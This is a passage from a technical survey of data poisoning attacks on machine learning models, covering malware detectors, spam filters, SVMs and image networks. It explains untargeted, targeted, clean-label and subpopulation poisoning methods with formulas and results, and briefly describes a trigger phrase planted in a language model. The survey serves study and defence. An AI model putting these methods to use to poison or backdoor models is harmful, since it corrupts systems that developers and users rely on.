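The percentages at the top correspond to between 328 and 6,575 apps. Lan and colleagues describe them as shares of the harmless apps, but the counts only fit if the percentages are shares of the whole training set. Since half of that set is harmless, the last column shows results for detectors trained with about 40 per cent of their harmless apps labelled as malware. Even then, three of the five detectors caught over 80 per cent of malware.

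No detector in the table lost more than two percentage points with 1 per cent of poison, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that this amount is enough to deny service. The claim fits better with the results at a stricter threshold, which allows false alarms on only 0.1 per cent of harmless apps. At that threshold, 1 per cent of poison cut the neural network's detection rate from 54.9 to 43.3 per cent. But each test set held only about 4,150 harmless apps, so the threshold depends on about four of them and will vary from one split to the next. The neural network's results did vary widely, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points.

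The same problem is worse in a smaller experiment with 1,000 apps. Eight poisoned apps lowered the neural network's result from 66.8 to 46.4 per cent at the 0.1 per cent setting, with standard deviations above 25 points. The experiment's test sets had about 100 harmless apps each, so this setting allowed no false alarms.

The damage can also take the form of false alarms. Lan and colleagues fixed the threshold so that the Drebin detectors caught 95 per cent of malware, then measured the share of harmless apps they flagged. As the poisoning rate rose from zero to 20 per cent, that share rose from 1.7 to 12.0 per cent for the SVM, from 0.6 to 3.0 per cent for the boosted trees and from 2.1 to 13.9 per cent for the neural network. The developer's choice of threshold determines whether customers see the damage as missed malware or false alarms.

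A real attack might do less harm than the simulated one, which seems to replace each harmless app with its mislabelled version. A real attacker would upload an altered copy, and the original might still enter the training set from the Google Play Store with the right label. The two would then have identical features and opposite labels, so their effects would partly cancel out.

Vassilev and colleagues write that developers can usually detect attacks of this kind by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, but Lan and colleagues write that the damage becomes noticeable only after deployment. Who is right depends on where the test labels come from. With the correct test labels that Lan and colleagues used, the damage is obvious at high poisoning rates. A developer who also takes test labels from VirusTotal could have spoofed apps in the test set, and would then count each false alarm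 on them as a correct detection.

### False alarms on one app

For the targeted attack, Lan and colleagues tried to make the detectors flag TikTok's Android app as malware. They added between 5 and 1,000 near-copies of the app to the training data, all labelled as malware. Each copy differed from the original in one feature. The copies existed only as lists of features, though the paper describes how an attacker could build such apps.

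Success here means that the detector flagged the unaltered TikTok app. The table gives the share of runs in which it did.

| Detector | 5 copies, 1% false alarms allowed | 5 copies, 0.1% allowed | 100 copies, 0.1% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
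| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Five copies, or 0.015 per cent of the training set, were enough at the looser threshold to make all five detectors flag TikTok as malware in most or all runs. The share of malware caught changed by less than one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at that share would release the detector. An untargeted attack had little effect at the same threshold, even with 328 poisoned apps.

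The stricter threshold made the attack harder because TikTok's score had to be higher than those of all but about four harmless test apps, instead of about 41. The linear SVM never flagged TikTok at that threshold, even with 1,000 copies, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the attack works regardless of the type of detector. TikTok was also the only target, so the results don't show how much the attack's success depends on the app chosen. An app with an unusual combination of features should be easier to single out than one that resembles hundreds of others.

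The attacker's formula, as Lan and colleagues write it, only maximises the loss on the target and does nothing to limit the effect on other apps. The side effects stayed small because the poison closely resembled TikTok and few other apps did, so the detectors could learn the false label without changing how they classified the rest.

The five copies must also reach the developer's training set, and uploading them to VirusTotal doesn't guarantee that. If the developer samples one in every hundred available files, the attacker would have to upload about 500 copies to expect five in the sample. Uploading 500 copies is still far less work than the untargeted attack.

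Lan and colleagues tried a defence called Deep k-NN, which compares each training app with its k nearest neighbours (the k apps with the most similar features) and looks for labels that disagree. At the looser threshold, it mostly failed against 100 copies of TikTok, because each copy's nearest neighbours were other copies with the same false label. The attack still worked in 90 to 100 per cent of runs on every detector, and its success against the neural network rose from 70 to 100 per cent. At the stricter threshold, with k = 11, the defence stopped the attack on the MaMaDroid detector, but the share of malware that detector caught fell from 55.5 to 9.2 per cent.

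The team tested the defence only against 100 copies. With five copies, each has at most four others among its 11 nearest neighbours, so correctly labelled harmless apps could outvote them. An attack with five copies may therefore be easier to filter out than one with 100.

### Families, vendors, groups and triggers

One file is clearly a targeted case and all files are clearly an untargeted one, but many attacks lie in between. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the chosen cases with a filter function F, which returns 1 for every input in a group and 0 for every input outside it. They then measure an attack with two numbers:

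target damage = (error rate after poisoning − error rate before), on inputs with F(x) = 1

collateral damage = (error rate after poisoning − error rate before), on inputs with F(x) = 0

The attack is targeted in the narrowest sense if F selects one input, and untargeted if F selects every input, since that leaves no inputs on which the attacker needs to preserve the detector's behavior.

Suppose an attacker wants the invented detector to miss every member of one malware family. The test set contains 50 files from that family, and the detector caught 49 of them before the attack. Afterward it catches none, so the target damage is 98 percentage points and, if nothing else changes, the collateral damage is zero. Total errors rise from 200 to 249, slightly above the normal range. If the test set had contained only 20 files from the family, the total would have stayed within that range. In either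 case, a developer who breaks the results down by family would see the problem immediately.

This attack is targeted, although the attacker can't list the targets in advance, because they include future members of the family that don't exist yet. The poison has to work on those too, so Jagielski and colleagues measure the damage on new members of the group that weren't used to design the poison. NIST's glossary entry for *targeted poisoning attack* refers to "a small number of targeted samples", which is a poor description of a family with thousands of members. But Vassilev and colleagues discuss attacks on whole groups under targeted poisoning, so the glossary's wording seems narrower than NIST's own usage.

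A targeted attack that causes false alarms on one vendor's software can be easy to notice. If 1,000 of the 10,000 test files came from that vendor, and the detector classified 980 of them correctly before the attack, flagging them all would raise the total to 1,180 errors and cut accuracy to 88.2 per cent. The developer would notice, but the attack would still be targeted because the attacker meant to spare everyone else's software. An untargeted attack so weak that it added only ten errors would go unnoticed. Targeted attacks are usually harder to detect because of their aim, but being hard to detect is not part of the definition.

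An investigator who finds poisoned data knows its effects but has to infer the attacker's aim. High target damage with almost no collateral damage is good evidence of a targeted attack. But a clumsy targeted attack on one vendor could also break the detector for many other vendors and look just like an untargeted attack.

When a model makes predictions about people rather than malware, an attacker can target a demographic group. Jagielski and colleagues attacked models that predict a person's gender from a photograph or income from census data, and defined some of their groups by characteristics such as race and age. An attack on one group is targeted even if the group is half the population, provided the attacker tries to keep performance the same for the other half. The distinction is less clear when the attacker wants to make a model unfair, because the aim is then a gap between groups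 rather than a particular error rate. Cinà and colleagues classify an attack on algorithmic fairness as untargeted and Jagielski and colleagues' attack on groups as targeted. The two-level formula would put both in the same class if both attackers try to preserve performance for everyone outside the group.

Suppose that poison makes a language model produce gibberish whenever a secret phrase appears in the input. The output is useless, as after an untargeted attack, but the model answers all other inputs normally. In the formula, C contains the inputs with the phrase and the condition protects the rest, so the attack is targeted. It differs from the attack on TikTok because somebody must put the phrase into the input. For this reason, Jagielski and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate class, in which the poisoned model should do well on all natural data and fail only on altered data.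 This distinction works when the trigger is a meaningless string of characters. If the trigger were a common word or a company's name, ordinary users would set it off by accident, and the backdoor would be hard to distinguish from an attack on a group of natural inputs.

### Names for the same attacks

"Targeted" describes how many cases an attack affects, but several taxonomies combine this with the kind of harm. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) separate the two in *The security of machine learning*, which extends their 2006 taxonomy and classifies attacks along three axes. An attack is causative if it influences training and exploratory if it doesn't, so all data poisoning is causative. An attack violates integrity if it lets harmful inputs through, and availability if it makes the system block harmless ones. The third axis is whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate, their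 word for untargeted.

Attacks on spam filters illustrate the differences between integrity and availability attacks, and between targeted and indiscriminate ones. To get a future advertisement past a filter, a spammer can rearrange its words into an innocent message and send that first. A filter that only counts words will learn to associate those words with legitimate mail. This is an integrity attack, targeted if the spammer has one advertisement in mind and indiscriminate if any of many versions would do. In an availability attack, the spammer sends junk mail full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to block normal messages.

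Vassilev and colleagues instead classify poisoning by how broadly it affects the model. They call it availability poisoning if it degrades the whole model and an integrity violation if it affects a few chosen inputs. The same attack can therefore have contradictory names, depending on which classification is used.

| Effect on the detector | Three-axis taxonomy of 2010 | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
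| Flags many harmless apps | Indiscriminate, availability | Availability poisoning |
| Misses malware of all kinds | Indiscriminate, integrity | Availability poisoning |
| Flags TikTok | Targeted, availability | Targeted poisoning, integrity |
| Misses one chosen malicious file | Targeted, integrity | Targeted poisoning, integrity |

Lan and colleagues call the attack on TikTok an integrity attack, in line with NIST. Barreno and colleagues would call it an availability attack, since it blocks something harmless. One of their examples is a merchant who gets a security system to treat a competitor's web traffic as an intrusion. The labels are reversed for detectors that watch industrial control systems. Vassilev and colleagues cite poisoned data that makes such a detector miss real attacks as availability poisoning, but Barreno and colleagues would call this an integrity violation because it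 lets attacks through.

For a malware detector, the three-axis version is more informative because missed malware and false alarms hurt different people and call for different responses. It still doesn't settle every case, because under the untargeted attack by Lan and colleagues, the same poisoned detector would violate integrity at one threshold and availability at another.

Whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer is a separate question. Cinà and colleagues call an attack error-specific if it aims for a particular wrong answer, and error-generic if any wrong answer will do. Jagielski and colleagues use "class-targeted" and "class-untargeted" for the same distinction, so an attack can be both targeted and class-untargeted. In the two-level problem, an attacker who will accept any wrong answer maximises the loss measured against the true label, while an attacker who wants a particular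 one minimises the loss measured against the label they want.

The distinction matters when a detector also names the malware family. When Lan and colleagues tested altered apps on VirusTotal, a standard tool for reconciling the engines' verdicts consistently assigned each app to the family of the file hidden inside it. An attacker could therefore choose which family a harmless app appears to belong to, as well as whether it looks malicious.

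## How untargeted attacks lower accuracy

An untargeted attacker has to change a model's answers on most kinds of input, and the training set holds far more clean examples than poisoned ones for nearly every kind. In a targeted attack, by contrast, five poisoned copies could get TikTok flagged because few other apps resemble it.

In the invented detector with its threshold halfway between two means, harmless files had a mean score of 2, malicious files had a mean of 8, and the threshold was 5. A threshold of 8 would make the detector miss three of the four malicious files, but the attacker would have to raise the harmless mean from 2 to 8. If scores stop at 10, poison has to make up three quarters of the harmless class. If scores have no upper limit, one file in a hundred in that class is enough, provided it scores 602. An attacker with a small share of the data therefore needs examples that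 each have much more influence than an ordinary one.

### Spam that contains a dictionary

SpamBayes, a free spam filter, learns a score for each word from messages already labelled as spam or legitimate:

score(w) = s / (s + h)

Here, s is the share of spam messages that contain the word w, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A small correction pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value. To classify a new message, the filter combines up to 150 of the most informative word scores into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

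*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on a spam filter using spam that contains a whole dictionary. Anyone can send such mail, and it is correctly labeled as spam. Once the filter retrains on it, the filter rates every word in the dictionary as more typical of spam.

A dictionary attack raises the spam scores of rare words most. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.09. After the filter trains on 101 more spam messages that each contain the whole dictionary, the word appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.83. A word found in 100 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.16. Legitimate messages contain many rare words, such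 as names and technical terms, so the attack affects nearly all legitimate messages.

Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack messages to a spam filter's training set of 10,000 real messages, half of them spam, so the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the training mail. The most damaging practical version of the attack used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. That figure includes messages marked "unsure", so the share blocked outright may be lower. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

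The 1 per cent figure understates the attacker's share of the training text, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet version had added 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail contained, so about 86 per cent of the words in the training set came from the attacker. A limit on message length would have stopped this version.

As early as 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), the filter's precision, the percentage of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

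### Why random label flips do little

Flipping an example's label does not give the example more weight, and random flips are spread across different wrong labels. If 20 per cent of the labels in a set of handwritten digits are flipped evenly at random, 80 per cent of the pictures of a 3 are still labelled 3, and each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 2 per cent. The best answer for these pictures is still 3, and a model will learn it if it is flexible enough to follow the majority but does not memorise single examples.

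This fits the results of Khan and Abusaqer, in which random flips lowered a random forest's accuracy far less than logistic regression's. They also infer that the damage affected all classes, because macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight, fell along with accuracy. That inference is weak because the classes were about equally large, and in that case the two measures move together even if most of the loss is in one class.

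### Moving a poisoned point uphill

An attacker can lower accuracy further by choosing the features of a mislabelled example as well. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how to do this for the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side, and training penalizes examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Only those examples and the ones exactly on the edge of the margin, together called the support vectors, affect the boundary, so moving any other example slightly does not change it.

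The attacker collects a validation set from the same source as the training data and tries to maximise the SVM's loss on it:

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

The sum runs over the attacker's validation examples (x, y), whose labels y are 1 or −1, and f is the SVM trained with the poisoned point x_c. Biggio and colleagues find a good x_c by gradient ascent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of steepest increase:

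1. Copy a training example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data plus this point.
3. Calculate the direction in which a small movement of the point would raise L fastest.
4. Move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction and update the SVM.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until L hardly rises any more.

Step 3 is the difficult one, because moving the point also moves the boundary. The parameters of a trained SVM satisfy a known set of equations, which Biggio and colleagues differentiate to get an exact formula for how the boundary responds. The formula holds only while the same examples remain support vectors, so the steps must be small. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which describes the same algorithm, warns against starting too close to the class whose label the point carries, because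 the point may then stop being a support vector, lose all influence and stop the search.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each SVM was trained on 100 images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The attack started with a randomly chosen image whose label had been flipped, then altered the image in steps, which raised the error well above what the flip alone had caused. The alterations also made the images look more like the digits they were falsely labelled as. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter.

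With only 100 training images, however, a single image can have a lot of influence. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested the attack on larger sets of ones and sevens. It became less effective as the training set grew, even though they kept the poison at 3 per cent of the clean data.

### Why neural networks are harder to damage

No exact formula like the one for SVMs exists for a neural network, whose training can end at many different sets of parameters. Lu and colleagues therefore estimate how training would respond to a change in the poison. If x is the poison, w the parameters, f the training loss on the mixed data and ℓ the validation loss, then the effect of x on ℓ is approximately

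−∇wx f · (∇ww f)⁻¹ · ∇w ℓ

The first factor depends on how changes in the poison alter the slope of the training loss, and the middle factor depends on how sharply that loss curves around its minimum. The last factor measures how the validation loss depends on the parameters. Together they estimate how far retraining would shift the parameters and how much harm the shift would do.

Earlier attacks computed poisoned images one by one. Lu and colleagues instead trained a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones in bulk, keeping the original labels. Their attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), was still slow, taking 162 hours on eight graphics processors against a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. An older method, the back-gradient attack, ran for 2,153 hours against a small digit-recognition network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points.

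Part of the difficulty lies in the mathematics of training. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, start from a bad model that the attacker would like the developer to end up with. Training can settle there only if the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel:

g_clean + ε·g_poison = 0

Here ε is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. With ε = 0.03, the average gradient of the poisoned examples must be about 33 times as large as that of the clean ones.

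For some losses, that is impossible. In logistic regression with two classes, let t measure how strongly the bad model favours a poisoned example's label. The example's pull towards that model is t/(1 + eᵗ). This never exceeds about 0.28 and fades as t grows, since an example that already fits well gives training little reason to change anything. The attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ (w·g_clean) / 0.28

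where w is the bad model's parameters. Below this threshold, no poison of any kind can produce that model. The squared error has no such ceiling, so even a tiny share of poison can move a regression line anywhere. The same is true of a mean, which is why one file with a score of 602 was enough.

The 2023 paper uses the cancellation condition in an attack called Gradient Canceling. The attacker trains a clean model, edits its parameters directly until it performs badly, and then adjusts the poisoned images until the two gradients nearly cancel. The table shows how much each attack lowered accuracy, in percentage points, with three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. In the last column, the poisoned images were limited to the normal range of pixel values.

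| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Label flips | TGDA | Gradient Canceling | Same, normal pixel range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | about 23 | 11.28 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 | – |

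A small drop in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. TGDA more than doubled the convolutional network's error rate, from 0.87 to 1.98 per cent, and the ResNet-18's, from 5.05 to 10.59 per cent. However, these experiments assumed a white-box attacker.

The threshold is also a weaker protection than it may seem. For the bad ResNet-18 that Gradient Canceling aimed to produce, Lu and colleagues estimate the threshold at 1.29 poisoned images per clean one, or 56 per cent of the final training set. They used the formula for two classes because it predicted the results better, but the limit they can prove for ten classes is about four times lower. The threshold also applies only to that particular bad model. With far less poison than the threshold, the attack did not produce that model but still lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, compared with 21.69 for editing the parameters directly.

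### Training only the last layer

Many developers now take a network that somebody else has trained on a large collection of images, freeze it, and use it to turn each picture into a list of features. They then train only a linear classifier on those features. Linear models were the easiest to damage in the experiments above, so this practice could bring back their vulnerability to poisoning.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* by adding 1,500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They used two frozen networks, one pre-trained on CIFAR-10 itself and the other on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The table gives test accuracy.

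| Poison | Network from CIFAR-10 | Network from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.71% | 93.03% |
| Gradient Canceling, no limit on the images | 60.17% | 53.68% |
| Gradient Canceling, images close to clean ones | 87.21% | 88.63% |
| Feature matching, tighter limit | 83.41% | 71.50% |
| Feature matching, looser limit | 77.24% | 59.58% |

The unlimited attack severely reduced accuracy, but its images were meaningless noise with pixel values up to 100 times larger than normal. Forcing them to resemble real photographs removed most of the effect. Feature matching recovered much of it. In this method, the attacker first calculates which features would do the most harm, then alters real photographs until the frozen network gives them similar features. With the ImageNet network, about a tenth of these images still had abnormal pixel values, so a simple range check would catch some of them.

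These image experiments are old, and their networks are small by current standards. In more recent experiments, neural networks have not always been the hardest models to damage. In the 2025 malware experiments by Lan and colleagues, the neural network did worst. All the label flips there were from harmless to malicious, so they could not cancel out as random flips do.

Khan and Abusaqer's 2026 comparison included no neural networks, but it provides a baseline for judging how much careful design adds to an attack. Randomly flipping 20 per cent of the labels lowered their logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 7.05 points. Gradient Canceling lowered a similar model's accuracy by 11.28 points with 3 per cent of poison, even when the poison stayed within the normal pixel range. The comparison is rough because the two studies used training sets of different sizes.

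### Would an accuracy check catch it?

One argument for treating untargeted poisoning as a minor threat is that it lowers accuracy, which developers measure before they release a model, so a model that fails never reaches its users. Cinà and colleagues apply this reasoning to outsourced training, where they consider it more promising for attackers to pursue aims that leave accuracy intact, such as making a model unfair or slow.

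A defence that Nelson and colleagues tested on the spam filter supports the argument. They trained the filter on 20 messages, with and without one candidate message, and counted how many of 50 other messages it got wrong. They repeated this five times for each candidate. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two perfectly. The method failed against a targeted version of the attack, in which the sender guesses words from one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Guessing 30 per cent of the words changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of 20 chosen emails.

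But the argument assumes that the developer has a clean test set, and a developer who takes test labels from VirusTotal, for example, may not have one. Even a clean test set shows only how accurate a model is, not how accurate it would have been without the poison. Lu and colleagues also trained their ResNet-18 on clean data, so they know that TGDA lowered its accuracy by 5.54 points. A developer who saw only the poisoned network's accuracy of 89.41 per cent might blame the design or the settings.

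Someone also has to test the model before it goes into use. Nelson and colleagues imagine an organisation that retrains its spam filter about once a week on all the mail it receives. If nobody tests each new version, users are left to discover the damage, and they rarely read their spam folders. Discovery may even help the attacker, because one purpose of the dictionary attack is to make the victim switch off the filter, which lets all the spam through. A developer who catches a poisoned update can keep using the old model, but it goes out of date while someone looks for the poisoned data.

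A slow decline in accuracy is harder to notice than a sudden one. Suppose the malware detector that makes 200 errors on 10,000 test files makes ten more after each weekly update, so that its errors double in 20 weeks. If the developer draws a fresh test sample every week, chance alone typically changes the count by about 20, which hides the weekly increase. Comparing each result with the first would reveal the trend in about a month, but detectors also get worse as new malware appears, so a developer who expects some decline may not suspect an attack.

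One way to tell poisoning from changes in malware is to run an old and a new version of the detector on the same recent, trusted files. If malware has changed, the version trained on newer data should do better. If that version does worse, something in the newer data is probably harming it, although accidental labelling mistakes would have the same effect.

A drop in accuracy is likely to reveal an untargeted attack if the developer tests every release on trusted data and has a clean model for comparison, but less likely to if the system retrains on incoming data without supervision. An attack's aim also does not always determine how visible it is. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, wrong labels on 5 per cent of the digits lowered the random forest's accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, or 11 test images, which could easily be chance. A backdoor in 20 per cent of the clothing images, meant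 to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged, lowered the linear SVM's accuracy by 3.30 points.

### Unlearnable examples

Some methods lower accuracy by slightly altering every training example. Researchers call the altered data unlearnable examples, and their usual purpose is to protect data. For instance, people who publish photographs may want to prevent others from training a useful model on them.

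Lu and colleagues describe a common method, which adds faint noise δ to each image and chooses it to make training easier:

min over w, min over δ of L(x + δ, y; w)

The model learns to predict the label from the noise in the training images, so it reaches a low training loss without learning much about what the pictures show. It then does badly on ordinary images, which lack the noise.

A high success rate for unlearnable examples is no evidence that an attacker could succeed by poisoning a small share of the data, such as 3 per cent. In ordinary untargeted poisoning, the poison has to counteract the clean examples, which keep moving the model towards the right answers. When every example carries the noise, there are no clean examples to counteract, so g_clean drops out of the cancellation condition. A high success rate also doesn't guarantee much protection if the developer can find clean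 pictures of the same things elsewhere. A frozen, pretrained network weakens the shortcut too, because it has already learned its features from other data. Lu and colleagues found that a popular version of the method became much less effective against such networks.

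## How targeted attacks change chosen predictions

To change a model's prediction on one chosen input, an attacker needs only enough poisoned data to outweigh the few training examples that resemble that input. An attacker who controls the labels can add copies of the input with the wrong label, as Lan and colleagues did with TikTok's app.

The number of copies needed depends on how closely the model fits individual training examples. Suppose a malware detector gives each file the majority label among the 11 most similar training files. Six mislabelled copies of the target are then enough to decide its label, whether the training set holds a thousand files or a million. If the model fits every training example exactly, one copy is enough, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The copies may have no effect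 on a less flexible model's prediction, as happened with Lan and colleagues' linear SVM at the stricter alarm threshold.

Attackers can't use mislabelled copies when someone else assigns the labels, so researchers looked for clean-label methods. They tested the best-known ones, which date from 2018 to 2021, on image classifiers that are small by current standards.

### Feature collision

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an image p that minimises

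‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network's last layer receives for image x. The first term pulls p's features towards the fish's. The second keeps p looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

A person correctly labels the poison image p "dog", and it enters the training set. A network trained only on clean data would classify p as a fish, because its features match those of the target, an image of a fish. Training on p therefore moves the decision boundary until p falls on the dog side. The target usually ends up there too, because it is so close to p in feature space.

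Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet. They froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image, a poisoning rate of 0.06 per cent. They repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack worked every time. Overall accuracy was 99.5 per cent without poison and fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points with it.

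Two conditions helped the attacker. The attacker knew the frozen network exactly, which is plausible because many developers download the same public networks. The last layer also had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100 per cent success is not generally possible.

The attack is much weaker when the victim trains all the layers, because the network can then change its early layers to group the poisoned dog with the other dogs again, and the boundary hardly moves. To counter this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned images from CIFAR-10 (0.1 per cent of the training set) and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The attack then worked up to 60 per cent of the time, though the victim started from a pre-trained network and adjusted it only slightly. Huang, Geiping and colleagues write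 in *MetaPoison* (2020) that feature collision fails against a network trained from scratch.

### Simulating the victim's training

MetaPoison also works on networks trained from random parameters. Simulating a whole training run for every small change to the poison would take too long, so the method simulates only two steps. With T for the clean data, P for the poison, L for the training loss and α for the step size, they are

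w₁ = w₀ − α∇L(T ∪ P, w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − α∇L(T ∪ P, w₁)

The attacker then adjusts the pixels of P so that the network with parameters w₂ comes closer to giving the target the wrong label.

Huang and colleagues simulated only two training steps, although real training takes about 100,000. They argue that the first steps supply most of the useful information, while numerical errors grow with every further step. A long simulation would also tailor the poison to one network, and the attacker can't know the victim's random starting point. They therefore averaged the result over 24 substitute networks at different stages of training, and restarted each from new random parameters once it had finished. This favours poison that works at any stage of training and from any starting point.

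Making 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 with MetaPoison, enough to fill 1 per cent of the training set, took about six hours on one graphics processor. Huang and colleagues report that MetaPoison did much better than earlier clean-label attacks and also worked on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for customers without revealing its methods. Their standard set-up left out data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as shifts and flips), but they tested its effect separately. Many developers use augmentation, and it could disturb carefully chosen pixels.

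### Aligning the gradients

*Witches' Brew*, which Geiping and others published in 2021, avoids simulating training steps. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and g_p the average gradient on the poisoned images with their correct labels. A training step of size η on the poison changes the parameters by −ηg_p, which changes the loss on the mislabelled target by approximately

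−η g_t · g_p

The attacker alters the poison's pixels to minimise the angle between the gradient of the loss on the poison and the gradient of the loss on the mislabelled target. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the poison moves the parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would. Di and colleagues' clean-label camouflage uses gradient matching for the opposite purpose, to restore the correct prediction for the target.

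Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-tested the method in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They poisoned 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch. They targeted 100 airplane pictures, using each of the nine other classes as the wrong answer, and the attack worked in 78.94 per cent of runs on average.

That figure is for one target at a time. Jagielski and colleagues used the same method, again with 500 poisoned images, against 30 pictures at once. When they drew the 30 at random from one class, the attack changed the labels of only 7.2 per cent of them on average, or about two pictures. When the 30 resembled one another, it changed 13.4 per cent.

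### When the attacker knows less

Most of these experiments give the attacker a lot of knowledge about the victim. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) measured what happens as that knowledge shrinks. Its FAIL model describes an attacker by the features they know about, the learning algorithm they know, the training examples they have (instances), and the features they can change (leverage).

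The StingRay attack starts with training examples that are similar to the target and already have the label the attacker wants. It copies some of the target's features into them and discards any that would harm the model's overall performance too much. In an Android malware task, the attacker wanted a linear SVM to classify a malicious app as harmless. The attacker poisoned the training data with harmless apps that had been given about ten of the malicious app's features, such as requests for certain permissions.

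Suciu and colleagues built more than 19,000 such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal to check whether they would keep their harmless label. The apps kept it in 89 per cent of cases.

Half of 1,717 attacks succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The successful ones needed 77 poisoned apps on average, about 0.09 per cent of a training set of some 85,000. Suciu and colleagues limited each attack to 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5 per cent, and most of the failed attacks reached that limit. The average of 77 therefore excludes the targets that would have needed the most poisoned apps.

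The table shows how often attackers with less knowledge or control thought they had succeeded, based on their own substitute model, and how often they actually succeeded.

| Attacker's limitation | Success on own model | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Doesn't know the SVM's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has about 44,000 similar apps, but none of the victim's | 36% | 29% |
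| Can change only features from the app's manifest file | 32% | 32% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |

Hiding the algorithm's settings hardly helped the defender, but hiding features nearly stopped the attack and left the attacker believing it had worked. The result for features qualifies Barreno and colleagues' doubts about secrecy, which concerned the algorithm and the training set. Hiding features may protect other systems less well. In the image task, attackers who couldn't see the edges of the pictures still succeeded in more than 60 per cent of cases.

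Limits on which data the attacker could change mattered most in a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, partly from posts on Twitter. The attacker could post tweets but could not alter the official vulnerability databases, and only 6 per cent of attacks worked.

### Attacking a whole group

Jagielski and colleagues call an attack on a whole group a subpopulation attack, and they choose the group in two ways. The first matches annotations, such as the age and race of the people in a set of portraits. The second works without annotations. The attacker trains a substitute network on similar data, sorts its internal representations into about 100 clusters, and can target any of them. Clusters from the last layer were easier to attack than clusters of raw pixels. In the five worst-hit groups, the damage was 32.7 points for last-layer clusters and 18.7 for pixel clusters.

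The attacker then takes examples of the group from their own data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues measure the amount of poison relative to the group's size, so a rate of 1 means one poisoned example for every genuine member. The table shows the increase in the error rate, in percentage points, averaged over the five clusters with the largest increases.

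| Data and model | Average group size | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Outside the group, rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG-16 | 181 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace portraits, VGG-16 | 38 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
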